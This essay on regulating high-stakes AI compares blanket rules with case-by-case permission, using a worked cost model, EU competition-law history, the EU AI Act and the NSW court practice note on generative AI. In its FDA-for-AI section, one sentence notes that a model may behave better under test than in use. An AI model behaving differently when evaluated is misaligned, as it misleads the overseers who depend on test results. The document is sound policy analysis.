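# Case-by-case permission versus blanket rules for high-stakes uses of AI

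## Blanket rules, permission on application, and the forms between them

Courts, governments and companies can control risky uses of artificial intelligence (AI) with two basic kinds of rule. A blanket rule permits or forbids a whole class of uses in advance, so nobody has to apply. A permission regime, or ex ante authorisation in legal language, requires someone to approve each use, product or user first. Regulators have long applied both to aircraft, medicines and pollution. The same choice now arises wherever an AI system's mistakes could do serious damage, including in trials, hospitals, policing and the export of advanced chips.

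Suppose a forensic accountant, appearing as an expert witness, wants a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of writing to produce text) to search several thousand invoices for signs of fraud. Under a blanket permission, the accountant can go ahead without asking and answers for any errors under an expert's ordinary duties. Under a blanket prohibition, the accountant must find another method, however well the model performs and however carefully someone checks its output. Under a permission regime, the accountant describes the plan to the judge and needs approval before starting. The Supreme Court of New South Wales's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) bars experts from preparing any part of a report with generative AI without first getting the court's permission. The same document also contains a blanket permission and a blanket prohibition. Lawyers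 may use generative AI for chronologies and summaries without asking, within limits on confidential material, and nobody may use it to generate the content of a witness statement.

A blanket permission can carry conditions. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), for instance, lets people prepare court documents with AI if they comply with its practice note, the court's published directions to those who appear before it. This is still a blanket permission because nobody has to apply for permission.

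The underlying difference is what happens when the authority does nothing. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of American regulatory permits by two law professors, distinguishes general permits, which an agency issues for a whole category of activity, from specific permits, which it issues to one applicant after examining that applicant's case. Activity under a general permit may proceed unless the agency withdraws its approval, while activity that needs a specific permit may not proceed until the agency approves it. Neglect by an understaffed office therefore lets activity continue under a general permit but blocks it where a specific permit is required.

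### The intermediate forms, from lenient to strict

A disclosure rule allows a use without approval but requires the user to report it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) applies such a rule to much evidence. If the accountant's case were in that court, the accountant could run the model and would then have to state at the start of the report where and how it was used. The judge could still give the evidence less weight. Biber and Ruhl describe a slightly stricter form, the notice of intent, under which a user tells the agency beforehand and may proceed unless the agency stops the activity.

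An exemption is a written exception that takes a class of cases out of a permission requirement or a ban. People inside the class have less to do than people under a disclosure rule, because they need not tell anyone. Exemptions still belong further along the scale than disclosure rules, because the permission requirement or ban applies to every case outside the exemption's wording. They also limit the regulator more than general permits do. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency cannot bring a single project that meets an exemption back under supervision, whereas it can tighten a general permit or withdraw it from a particular holder.

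Some regimes approve the user instead of the use. With a driving licence, for example, the state tests the driver once and does not approve each journey. Applied to AI, this would mean vetting a laboratory or a hospital but not its individual queries. Other regimes approve a product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which considers how licensing might apply to the most advanced AI models, uses aviation as one of its examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then separately certifies the manufacturer to build copies of it. When a regime approves a user or a product, one review covers many later uses, but the reviewer has to judge those uses before they happen, and a trusted laboratory may take up a purpose that it never mentioned.

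A waiver releases one named user or use from a requirement that otherwise applies, while an exemption covers anyone who fits a description. Official usage is looser. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, reserves "waiver" for cases where Congress has expressly authorised the release and "exemption" for cases where the authority is only implied, but acknowledges that agencies use both words in various ways. ACUS is mainly concerned with fairness, because releasing some parties and not others can be biased or appear so. It therefore advises agencies to treat similar applicants alike and give written reasons. An agency that has granted many similar waivers should also consider rewriting the rule.

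Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its own facts, without a default towards approval or refusal. Under a presumption of denial, people may still apply, but officials refuse them unless they show a strong reason for approval. If no applicant ever succeeds, the presumption has the same effect as a blanket prohibition, except that people can still apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain AI chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but the reviewer's starting point changed.

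This order ranks the forms of rule, but a particular rule's results may not follow it. An office that reviews every case but approves readily may allow far more than a narrowly worded exemption. A legislature can also combine forms. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers in the European Union's general law on AI: prohibited uses, tightly regulated high-risk uses, uses that carry only transparency duties, and a largely unregulated remainder. The high-risk tier is hard to place in the order because a provider must meet the law's requirements before selling the system, but in most cases does not need a licence from a public authority.

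### When the decision comes, and how precise the test is

Arguments about such rules often confuse timing with precision. Timing is whether somebody decides on a particular use before it begins or only afterwards, when a complaint or an accident brings it to light. Precision is whether the decision depends on a fixed rule, which people can apply to their own case in advance, or on an open standard, which leaves the weighing to the decision-maker. The timing of a decision does not imply the unlimited official discretion that critics of permission regimes tend to picture, or the crude disregard for the facts that critics of blanket rules tend to picture.

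The chip rule combines case-by-case permission with a fixed test. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must score below 21,000 on the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of total processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter can check both figures on a specification sheet before applying. Chips that fail to meet either limit face the presumption of denial, while officials keep discretion over every chip that qualifies.

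The leave requirement for expert reports shows the opposite. Applicants to the Supreme Court of New South Wales must identify the proposed use, the program and its version, the documents they intend to enter, and the benefit they expect. The court does not say how large the benefit must be or what would outweigh it, so the accountant can supply all the required information and still be unsure whether the court will grant leave.

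Rules applied after the fact vary in the same way. The same court's ban on using generative AI to rephrase a witness's written evidence is fairly fixed. The Federal Court of Australia sets a very open standard, expecting that no use will "adversely affect the administration of justice", and warns that misuse may lead to costs orders.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a survey of the economic analysis of law, helps to explain why people confuse the two questions. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set in advance, and a standard as one whose content an adjudicator decides after the act. A rule might list the substances that a factory may not release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide later which ones those are. Kaplow treats the number of distinctions a law draws as a separate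 matter. A standard need not draw more of them than a rule, though commentators often assume it does because an adjudicator may in principle consider everything. Adjudicators have limited time, and Kaplow observes that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to set a fair tax payment. So a judge with open discretion over AI in expert reports might look closely at the model and the data, or might consider only two facts.

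Kaplow notes that this scheme needs some adjustment for licences, because the analysis mostly assumes that people act first and face a court later. A licensing decision directly governs future conduct, so finer distinctions are worth more. It also matters less whether people know the law, because the reviewer tells them whether they may proceed. An open standard is therefore less likely to lead to unintended violations when people need permission first than when they are punished afterwards, but applicants have to wait for a decision.

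The main argument for deciding beforehand is that some harm cannot be repaired later. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose making a high-risk system unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They argue that a regulator who acts late may have no harmless option. For example, Italy's data protection authority acted in 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot, and against ChatGPT after many people had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but say that the loss distressed many users. The news reports they cite for this are about Replika, so the scale of the distress is uncertain. Still, withdrawing a tool from people who rely on it does harm that refusing it at the outset would have avoided.

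The obvious objection to case-by-case permission is the volume of applications. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard may not seem workable when companies of every size already use AI, and they would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest firms, such as systems that affect more than a million people. A threshold of this kind is itself a blanket rule that determines who has to apply.

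### High-stakes uses

A use of AI is high-stakes when its errors are serious, hard to reverse, or borne by people who did not choose them. A missed tumour is serious, an exporter cannot easily recall a chip after it has reached another country, and the defendant in a fraud trial did not pick the software that the accountant ran on the invoices. The last condition matters because people have less reason to be careful with a tool when they gain from it and somebody else bears its errors.

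"High-risk" in European law is narrower than "high-stakes". The AI Act applies the label partly through a list of areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), adding a new use requires an assessment that its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Act thus identifies risky uses largely by class. A use may be high-stakes without appearing on the list. Chip exports, for example, fall under trade law.

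### Four questions to ask of any rule

We can compare rules as different as a judge's permission and an export licence by asking how much work each rule creates, how people evade it, what the rule-maker learns from it, and whether people still adopt the useful applications.

A rule's administrative load is the time and money that applicants and reviewers spend on it, including delay. Every form of rule has some, but the timing differs. An agency that issues a general permit must study the whole class of activity first and has little to do afterwards, while one that issues specific permits postpones the study and repeats it for each applicant. Biber and Ruhl add that much of an applicant's cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small organisations, while established ones find each renewal easier than the first application. A rule with a heavy load may still be good. Kaplow notes that high spending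 on compliance can mean that many people are considering acts whose merits depend on the details, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents.

Gaming means changing the description, design or route of a use to get a lighter rule without lowering the risk. An expert might describe an analysis as transcription, which the New South Wales rule does not restrict. A chip designer might lower a specification to just under a limit, or an exporter might ship through a third country. Fixed tests are the easiest to design around because everyone knows where the limit is. Tax law has long had this problem, and Kaplow points out that a more complicated law can save money overall if it makes elaborate avoidance schemes pointless. Open standards are harder to design around, but they favor applicants who write persuasively. The simplest way to evade a disclosure rule is to not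 disclose the use.

Rule-makers learn about actual uses from applications, disclosures and reports. An agency that collects applications can add them up and see how common an activity is and where its effects fall. Under a general permit with no reporting duty, it doesn't even know who is doing what. The Federal Court of Australia expects disclosures to provide evidence for reviewing its practice note. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a related trade-off. A regulator that doesn't know each firm's compliance costs can wait, watch what firms do, and then set a better-fitting requirement, but firms that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust. Rule-makers probably learn least from a blanket prohibition, because law-abiding users stop and the others have a strong reason to hide.

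Requiring permission reduces adoption in two ways. A reviewer may turn down a use that would have done good, which is a false refusal (a false approval lets through a use that does harm). Or people may never apply, or may put off a project while they wait, and the resulting loss of harmless or useful applications is the chilling effect. When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its presumption of denial for certain chips, it forecast about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect refusal. The forecast covers applications, not approvals, but it gives a rough measure of an effect that usually leaves no record, whereas a false refusal leaves a file that someone can reopen. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a permission regime does little damage, since the doubtful applicants may have stayed away.

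## When it pays to review each use

Whether a permission regime is worth having depends on how many of the proposed uses are harmful, how much the others are worth, how often reviewers make mistakes and what each review costs. Legal economists worked out most of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, and applying it takes only simple arithmetic.

### Writing a rule, applying it, or relying on lawsuits

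Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically cost more to write than standards, because somebody must work out their content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to interpret them before acting and a court has to do so again afterwards. The frequency of the conduct therefore matters. A legislature can spread the cost of one careful study over thousands of similar cases, but the same study would not be worth its cost for something that happens twice in a decade.

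Frequency affects the choice between a blanket rule and case-by-case permission in the same way. If the study behind a blanket rule costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 uses, provided it sorts good uses from harmful ones about as well as reviewers would. That is hard to do with a new technology, because the people writing the rule have seen few cases. So it can make sense to review the early cases one by one and write the rule later, even for a use that everyone expects to become common.

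A government can also let people act without approval and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between this liability and direct regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it would actually face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability suits an accountant who uses a language model on a client's books, because the accountant knows the data better than an official would and a client who loses money will probably notice and sue. Liability works poorly for a small company whose software gives slightly worse advice to thousands of patients, because few of them could trace an illness to the software and the company could not compensate them all.

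Shavell thought that practice roughly follows these considerations, with lawsuits covering ordinary accidents and regulation covering major hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that combining the two is generally best, because regulators know too little about individual risks, while some people who cause harm cannot pay for it or are never sued.

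### A cost model

Take a class of uses in which a share p would do harm and the rest would do good. A good use is worth b, and a harmful one costs h. Reviewers wrongly refuse a share x of the good uses and wrongly approve a share y of the harmful ones. Every review costs c, which covers the applicant's effort as well as the reviewer's. The average result per proposed use is then:

- blanket permission: (1 − p)b − ph
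- blanket prohibition: 0
- review: (1 − p)(1 − x)b − pyh − c

Prohibition yields 0 because nothing happens, good or bad. Suppose that b is 10, h is 50, x is 0.1, y is 0.2 and c is 2, so that reviewers approve nine good uses in ten and stop four harmful ones in five. The best rule then changes with the share of harmful uses:

| Share of harmful uses (p) | Blanket permission | Blanket prohibition | Review |
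|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **9.4** | 0 | 6.81 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | **5.1** |
| 50% | −20 | **0** | −2.5 |

When 1% of uses are harmful, reviewers spend 2 on every case to catch a rare harm, and they refuse some good uses. When 50% are harmful, reviewers still approve one in five harmful uses, and the damage from those outweighs the benefit of the good uses they approve. With these numbers, blanket permission does better than review when fewer than about 7% of uses are harmful, and prohibition does better than review when more than about 37% are.

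Review has its largest advantage over blanket permission and prohibition at about 17%, where both average zero and review yields 3.8. Rule-makers therefore have the most reason to look at individual cases when they cannot decide whether to allow or ban a class of uses, and much less reason when they are confident either way.

In the 10% class, review prevents harm worth 4, loses good uses worth 0.9 and has a cost c of 2, so it comes out 1.1 ahead of permission. Each increase in c reduces that lead by the same amount, so permission becomes better than review once c passes 3.1. If c is above about 5.8, review is not worthwhile at any share of harmful uses.

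The reviewers' accuracy matters as much as their cost. If the cost of review, c, stays at 2, review in the 10% class is worse than permission once reviewers approve more than 42% of the harmful uses. In the 50% class, review beats a ban only if they approve fewer than 10% of the harmful uses. Review of very dangerous classes therefore requires very accurate reviewers, and a rule-maker who doubts that such reviewers exist should prefer a ban.

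High stakes can justify review even when harm is rare. If a bad use causes 500 in harm instead of 50, and 1% of uses are bad, blanket permission yields 4.9 and review yields 5.91.

Lawsuits change p in the model, since some people will abandon a harmful use if they expect to pay for the damage. In the 10% class, permission does better than review once the fear of damages deters about three in ten harmful users, even if that fear also deters users under review. This calculation leaves out the cost of the lawsuits.

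The figures are invented, and for most uses of AI nobody knows p beforehand. The model also assumes that enough good uses can make up for any harm, which many people would reject when the harm is a death or a wrongful conviction. It is more useful for showing which facts a dispute depends on than for producing an answer.

### Delay

Review also takes time, and the delay grows faster than the workload. Suppose an office can decide an average of 100 applications a month, and both the arrival of applications and the time each one takes vary at random. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from filing to decision, in months, as 1/(capacity − arrivals). With 80 applications a month, the average is 1/20 of a month, or about a day and a half. With 99, it is a full month. With 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit, so there is no stable average.

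Increasing applications from 80 to 99 a month, a rise of less than a quarter, thus makes the wait twenty times longer, because an office that is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up after a run of difficult cases. In the 10% class, where review is better than permission by 1.1, that whole advantage disappears at 99 applications a month if the average applicant loses more than 1.1 from a month's delay. At 80 applications, the loss from a month's delay would have to exceed 22.

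Exempting 19 of the 99 applications would cut everyone else's wait from a month to a day and a half. This can justify an exemption that lets a few harmful uses through. It is also a reason to worry about permission requirements that cover trivial cases, since reviewing those delays the serious ones.

Real offices rarely let a backlog grow forever. They may hire more reviewers, or spend less time on each file and make more mistakes. Applicants may also give up, which shortens the queue without solving the problem.

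### Notifying agreements in European competition law

European competition law had the same problem on a large scale. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, prohibited agreements between companies that restrict competition, but allowed exceptions for those that met certain conditions. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), the negotiators disagreed over whether agreements that met the conditions should be valid automatically or only after an authority approved them, and left the choice to later legislation. In 1962 the member states' governments chose approval, in Regulation 17. Companies did not have to notify the Commission, the Community's executive, of their agreements, but they generally could not get an exemption unless they did, and only the Commission could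 grant one.

One aim of the system was to gather information. Commission officials knew little about the markets they had to police, and the victims of restrictive agreements seldom thought to complain. Companies responded in great numbers, and by 1967, four years after the system started, 37,450 cases had piled up, or about 780 a month. To grant a formal exemption, the Commission had to investigate, publish a notice inviting comments, consult an advisory committee and publish its decision. By the 1990s, it had to publish the notice and the decision in 11 languages.

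The Commission reduced its caseload by removing whole classes of agreement from individual review. It announced in 1970 that agreements of minor importance fell outside the prohibition. It also issued block exemptions, blanket permissions for defined categories such as franchising or joint research, and it credits them with a considerable fall in individual applications. For the remaining agreements, its staff began sending "comfort letters" in the early 1970s, in which a director told the companies that their agreement appeared to be lawful or to qualify for exemption. By 1999 the Commission was sending 150 to 200 of these letters a year and closing more than 90% of notifications informally, either with a letter or by simply filing the case.

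Comfort letters were quick because they skipped most of the procedure, which also gave them less weight. The Court of Justice held in 1980 that they did not bind national courts. A company that notified and waited could therefore still receive something short of permission.

Some companies wanted the delay. Once the Commission opened proceedings, national competition authorities lost their power over the case and national courts could suspend their own proceedings, so a company under pressure could notify its agreement to the Commission to stall the case at home. WilmerHale (2002), a law firm, described the same tactic to its clients. In the queueing model, waiting discourages applications, but here it attracted some from the companies that most needed scrutiny.

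The Commission concluded that making the system work would take enormous resources. In its case for reform, reproduced in the legislative database EU Monitor, it called prior authorisation by a single body "completely unsustainable" with ten or more countries about to join. Member states' governments replaced the system with Regulation 1/2003. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, and authorities and courts check afterwards. WilmerHale warned that companies with borderline agreements would feel the change most, since they could no longer ask first.

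The white paper argues for a reform that its publisher wanted, so it may overstate the old system's faults. But it credits prior approval with producing a uniform body of rules when some member states had no competition law. Once those rules existed, officials probably learned much less from each further notification, and a permission regime that had been worthwhile in 1962 no longer was.

### Two kinds of gaming

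Users who game the review process usually try to avoid a review or to pass it. They can redescribe a use so that it falls into a class with lighter requirements, or tailor an application to what reviewers want to see.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives an example of redescription from the car industry. Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of a 2001 model so that it counted as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were stricter for passenger cars. But imported light trucks were taxed, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts, which made them trucks again.

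In the cost model, if three in ten harmful uses in the 10% class escape review through redescription while every harmless use is still reviewed, the result of review drops from 5.1 to 3.96, slightly worse than having no review at all. But each harmless use that leaves review gains 3 on average, because it avoids the burden of review and the risk of being wrongly refused. Each harmful use that leaves adds 38 in net losses. An exit from review is therefore worthwhile if it releases at least 13 harmless uses for every harmful one.

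Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act lets providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, take their own systems out of the high-risk class if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify, for example, because it performs only a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment a person will make. A system that profiles individuals always stays in the high-risk class. No official has to approve the provider's decision beforehand, although the Act does require prior authorisation for some police uses of face recognition.

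Under amendments made in 2026, the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems will now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Providers still have the power to classify their own systems, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns that they may use it for "risk hacking". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't say how to combine them, and the Commission has published no method. A provider can therefore choose a method that puts its system in the lighter class.

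Education is one of the listed areas, so software that assesses pupils' work starts out as high-risk. A provider might remove it from that category by describing it as a check on marks a teacher has already given. If teachers adopt whatever mark the software suggests, the new description has not lowered the risk. Yew and colleagues expect companies to add "human veneers" of this sort, and point out that people tend to rely too much on advice from AI.

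Companies have a strong incentive to obey the letter of the law while avoiding its burdens. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that observers have documented little avoidance so far, because the law is new, and they argue largely from older cases such as Chrysler's.

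Honest providers may also struggle to classify their systems. In 2023, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using or might use. It placed 18% in the high-risk class and could not classify about 40% with confidence, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The institute worked from drafts of the Act, before Article 6(3) took its final form, so the proportions may be different now. But where two readings are defensible, even an honest provider will tend to choose the cheaper one.

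Applicants who cannot avoid a review can tailor what they submit by learning which phrases and test results reviewers accept, hiring people who have won approval before, and leaving out whatever the form does not ask about. In the model, this raises the false-approval rate even though the uses themselves have not changed. It also puts less experienced applicants at a disadvantage, so false refusals may rise too. A company that expects to apply again has more reason to be candid than a one-time applicant, because reviewers remember who misled them.

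### Who applies, and what the regulator learns

A regulator that reviews applications learns only about the people who apply. Suppose that applying costs a user 2 and that reviewers approve 90% of harmless uses. The user would apply for a harmless use worth 10, which has an expected value of 9, but not for one worth 2, which has an expected value of 1.8. With these numbers, every harmless use worth less than about 2.2 is lost. A clinic might apply to use a diagnostic system but never apply to have a language model reword its appointment letters. Each such loss is small, but there may be a great many.

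Harmful users may not drop out in the same way, because the harm often falls on others and the user may gain a lot. Suppose 10 of 100 intended uses are harmful, and 40 harmless users with little to gain don't apply. The regulator then sees 10 harmful uses among 60 applications, or 17%, and may conclude that the whole class is much more dangerous than it is. If the regulator responds with a longer form, more harmless users stay away and the next batch of applications looks even worse.

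Applications can also make a class of uses look safer than it is, because people who expect a refusal may go ahead without asking. A regulator cannot tell from the applications alone whether it is overestimating or underestimating the risk, so it needs some evidence about people who did not apply, from sources such as inspections, complaints or surveys.

Requiring permission can also produce new information. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how medicines worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks approval could also lead AI companies to produce evidence about their systems, which they now have little reason to do. It argues that fines are a weaker incentive because rich technology companies can budget for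 them.

### The debate over approving AI models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, is the usual example in proposals to license the most advanced AI models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Companies follow the regulator's testing methods because they need its approval, and the regulator has evidence to judge because companies have run the tests. Since regulators usually demand stronger evidence than a company would want for itself, companies also test more than they otherwise would. Most of the cost comes from the experiments before the decision, so c is high in the cost model, and the justification for approval regulation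 is that y is low.

Medicines suit case-by-case approval unusually well. The regulator approves a particular molecule and knows which company is responsible for it. Researchers have established ways of measuring common dangers such as liver damage, and a company would find it hard to run trials or sell a medicine in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions yet. Developers and customers can alter a model after approval by training it further or building other software around it, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. Many people who use and adapt a model may also lack the expertise, or the access to its inner workings, needed to test it.

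Carpenter and Ezell are most concerned about the tests. A drug trial estimates the probability of known harms from large samples, but nobody can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause, let alone assign probabilities to them. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Nobody can therefore put a trustworthy figure on y, and the case for review depends heavily on y when harm is severe.

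Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI developers face far less routine inspection than banks or drug companies. Training an advanced model requires a great deal of computing power, so suppliers may be able to reveal unreported projects, but that would not stop a developer in a country with weaker rules.

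Despite these difficulties, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour approval before release. They think that regulating after a disaster, which worked well for aviation, may be too late for AI. They expect American courts to allow such a regime even if the First Amendment protects AI models, but say that Congress would have to pass a new law. They also concede that an agency's ordinary procedures may be too slow to keep up with AI development.

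*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects mainly to delay, arguing that a late approval could hold back uses across the whole economy, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws. The essay adds that large companies can afford lawyers and postponed launches, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot, which agrees with what Biber and Ruhl found about fixed costs. It is right about how much delay could hold back, but the harm from a bad model can spread just as widely. Approving a general-purpose model means deciding on thousands of uses at once, so the review cost per use is tiny, but every mistake, whether approving a bad model or holding back a good one, is very harmful.

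The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval but considers informal control worse. In 2026 the White House created a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models. When the AI company Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House invoked export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions. Cato calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise and complains that the government published no safety standard, relied on verbal evidence and offered no appeal. Under formal licensing, a company would at least know what to prove and could challenge a refusal. The secrecy also limits what others, including the next company to release a model, can learn from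 the episode.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators may be able to build up to approval regulation for AI through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers improve the tests. American drug regulation developed in much this way. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could only inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their medicines worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this approach, the worst harms from AI might happen while regulators are still learning, and might be hard to recover from.

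## New South Wales: asking a judge for leave to use generative AI in expert reports

Courts have to choose among the same kinds of rule, even when the use is a single report in one lawsuit. The Supreme Court of New South Wales combined four of them in Practice Note SC Gen 23, which Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued in November 2024 and revised before it took effect on February 3, 2025. As described earlier, the note allows some uses freely, bans some and requires permission for others. It also allows people to write arguments with generative AI if they check the citations.

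### Four rules in six pages

Nobody has to ask permission or report it afterwards when they use generative AI for tasks such as preparing chronologies, indexes, witness lists and briefs, or summarising documents and transcripts. The same applies to prosecutors drafting a Crown Case Statement, which outlines the case against the accused. The rules also do not cover tools that only correct spelling, transcribe, translate or format text, or ordinary search engines and legal databases, because the court's definition of generative AI excludes them.

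Lawyers and people representing themselves may use generative AI to draft written submissions, which set out their arguments to the court. The author must confirm in the submissions that every case and statute cited exists, is accurate and is relevant, and must check references to the evidence in the same way. The author cannot rely solely on another AI program for these checks. No judge reviews the draft in advance, so this is a blanket permission with a condition.

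The ban covers the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements and character references. AI may help with preparatory work, such as sorting a witness's old emails before an interview, but the statement must reflect the witness's own knowledge. Every affidavit must also state that generative AI did not produce its content, which adds a little work even for people who never considered using AI. In exceptional cases a judge may give permission (called "leave") to use AI for a document attached to an affidavit.

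Paragraph 20 requires leave before an expert uses generative AI to draft or prepare any part of the content of an expert report. Read literally, the outright ban might also cover experts, because it extends to material that reflects a witness's "evidence and/or opinion". But Bell (2025), in *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI*, a speech to barristers, inserted "non-expert" before "opinion" when describing that passage, so he evidently did not mean the ban to cover experts.

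### One application, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler sues its former finance manager for paying false invoices, and hires the forensic accountant from the earlier example as its expert. The accountant wants a large language model to read all 6,000 invoices and pick out the suspicious ones. The accountant needs leave even to search documents this way, because the court gives the interrogation of "very large data sets" as an example of using AI to prepare a report. The wholesaler's lawyer, who must tell the accountant about these rules at the outset, would normally apply for leave.

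The application has to describe the proposed use. The accountant would ask the model to flag duplicate invoice numbers, suppliers with no registered business, and amounts just below the level that needed a second signature, and would then personally examine every flagged invoice. The application must name the program and version, and state whether the program is closed-source or open-source or has privacy or confidentiality settings. It must explain the benefit, which here is that the accountant could cover all the invoices in four days instead of a sample in three weeks. It must also identify the documents the accountant would enter, here the invoices, the ledger and the list of approved suppliers.

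If the wholesaler obtained some of the invoices by subpoena, the lawyer must also be satisfied that the program will keep them confidential. The judge then decides, probably after hearing from the manager's lawyers. The practice note sets no deadline or test for the decision.

If the judge grants leave, the accountant's report must identify the parts that rely on generative AI, and the program and version. An annex must record how the accountant used the model, including the prompts, the default values and any variables the accountant set. If a professional code of practice covers the use of AI, the accountant must attach the code. The record could be short if the accountant ran the same instruction on every invoice, but a week of questions and follow-ups could fill hundreds of pages. The judge may excuse the accountant from annexing a record that is too long or unnecessary.

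Bell says the need for a record follows from the ordinary law of expert evidence, which requires experts to set out their reasoning so that the court can understand it and the opposing party can test it. Otherwise, as a 2001 judgment put it, the opposing barrister has to "cross-examine in the dark". Bell adds that an expert may not be able to explain a conclusion that came from a machine. The annex would show what the accountant asked, and the manager's own expert could repeat the search if the same version of the model were still available, but it would not show why the model passed over a particular invoice.

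The wholesaler may also be able to avoid the application. Reviewing documents with AI does not require leave, so the wholesaler's lawyer could have a model go through the invoices and give the accountant a list of suspicious ones. The accountant would then write the report without AI. It is unclear whether this counts as using AI to "prepare" the report. The court expressly allows AI in preparatory work for affidavits, but does not say whether the same applies to expert reports.

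### Reports written before there is a judge to ask

Some experts have to write their reports before a court case exists. Someone suing a surgeon for negligence, for example, generally has to file an expert's report with the claim, and an injured worker seeking damages from an employer relies on reports included in a statement served before the case begins. No judge is handling the matter yet, so nobody can give leave in advance.

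Paragraph 23 reverses the order for these cases. The expert may use generative AI first, and at the first directions hearing, a short hearing where a judge sets the timetable, the claimant must ask for leave to rely on the report. A refusal is much more expensive here because the claimant has already paid for the report and may have to commission another, while in an ordinary case a refusal wastes only the cost of the application. A cautious lawyer who cannot predict the decision will probably tell the expert not to use AI, and the court's files will not record that choice.

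As worded, the duty to annex a record of prompts applies only to an expert who obtained *prior* leave. An expert in a negligence case may therefore have no duty to keep a record, although a claimant without one would have little to show the judge.

### From a flat ban to the lawyer's own check

The first version of the note, in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024), contained a second outright ban. Nobody could enter documents produced under legal compulsion, documents obtained by subpoena, or information under a suppression order into any generative AI program. In a large civil case, much of what one side knows about the other comes from compelled production and subpoenas, so the ban would have kept AI away from many of the documents that most needed sorting.

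According to Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute*, Bell told lawyers at a briefing on December 2, 2024, that the prohibitions would apply even to closed systems that firms had paid to build. He changed the rule eight weeks later. The Supreme Court of New South Wales said in a short announcement, *AI Practice Note* (2025), that the change addressed issues people had raised in writing and at the briefing.

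Lawyers may now enter protected material into a generative AI tool if they are satisfied that it will stay within a controlled platform whose supplier is bound to keep it confidential, that it will be used only for that case, and that nobody will use it to train a model. Lawyers make this decision themselves and don't have to file anything.

Most of the other changes also relaxed the rules. The court excluded translation tools from its definition of generative AI, allowed preparatory work for affidavits, and narrowed the rule against checking submissions with AI so that it bars only checks done solely with AI. But the court tightened the rules for software that builds chronologies from original documents. In November, such software fell outside the definition, so the ban on entering protected material did not apply to it. The revised note lists chronologies as a permitted use but subjects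 them to the confidentiality conditions.

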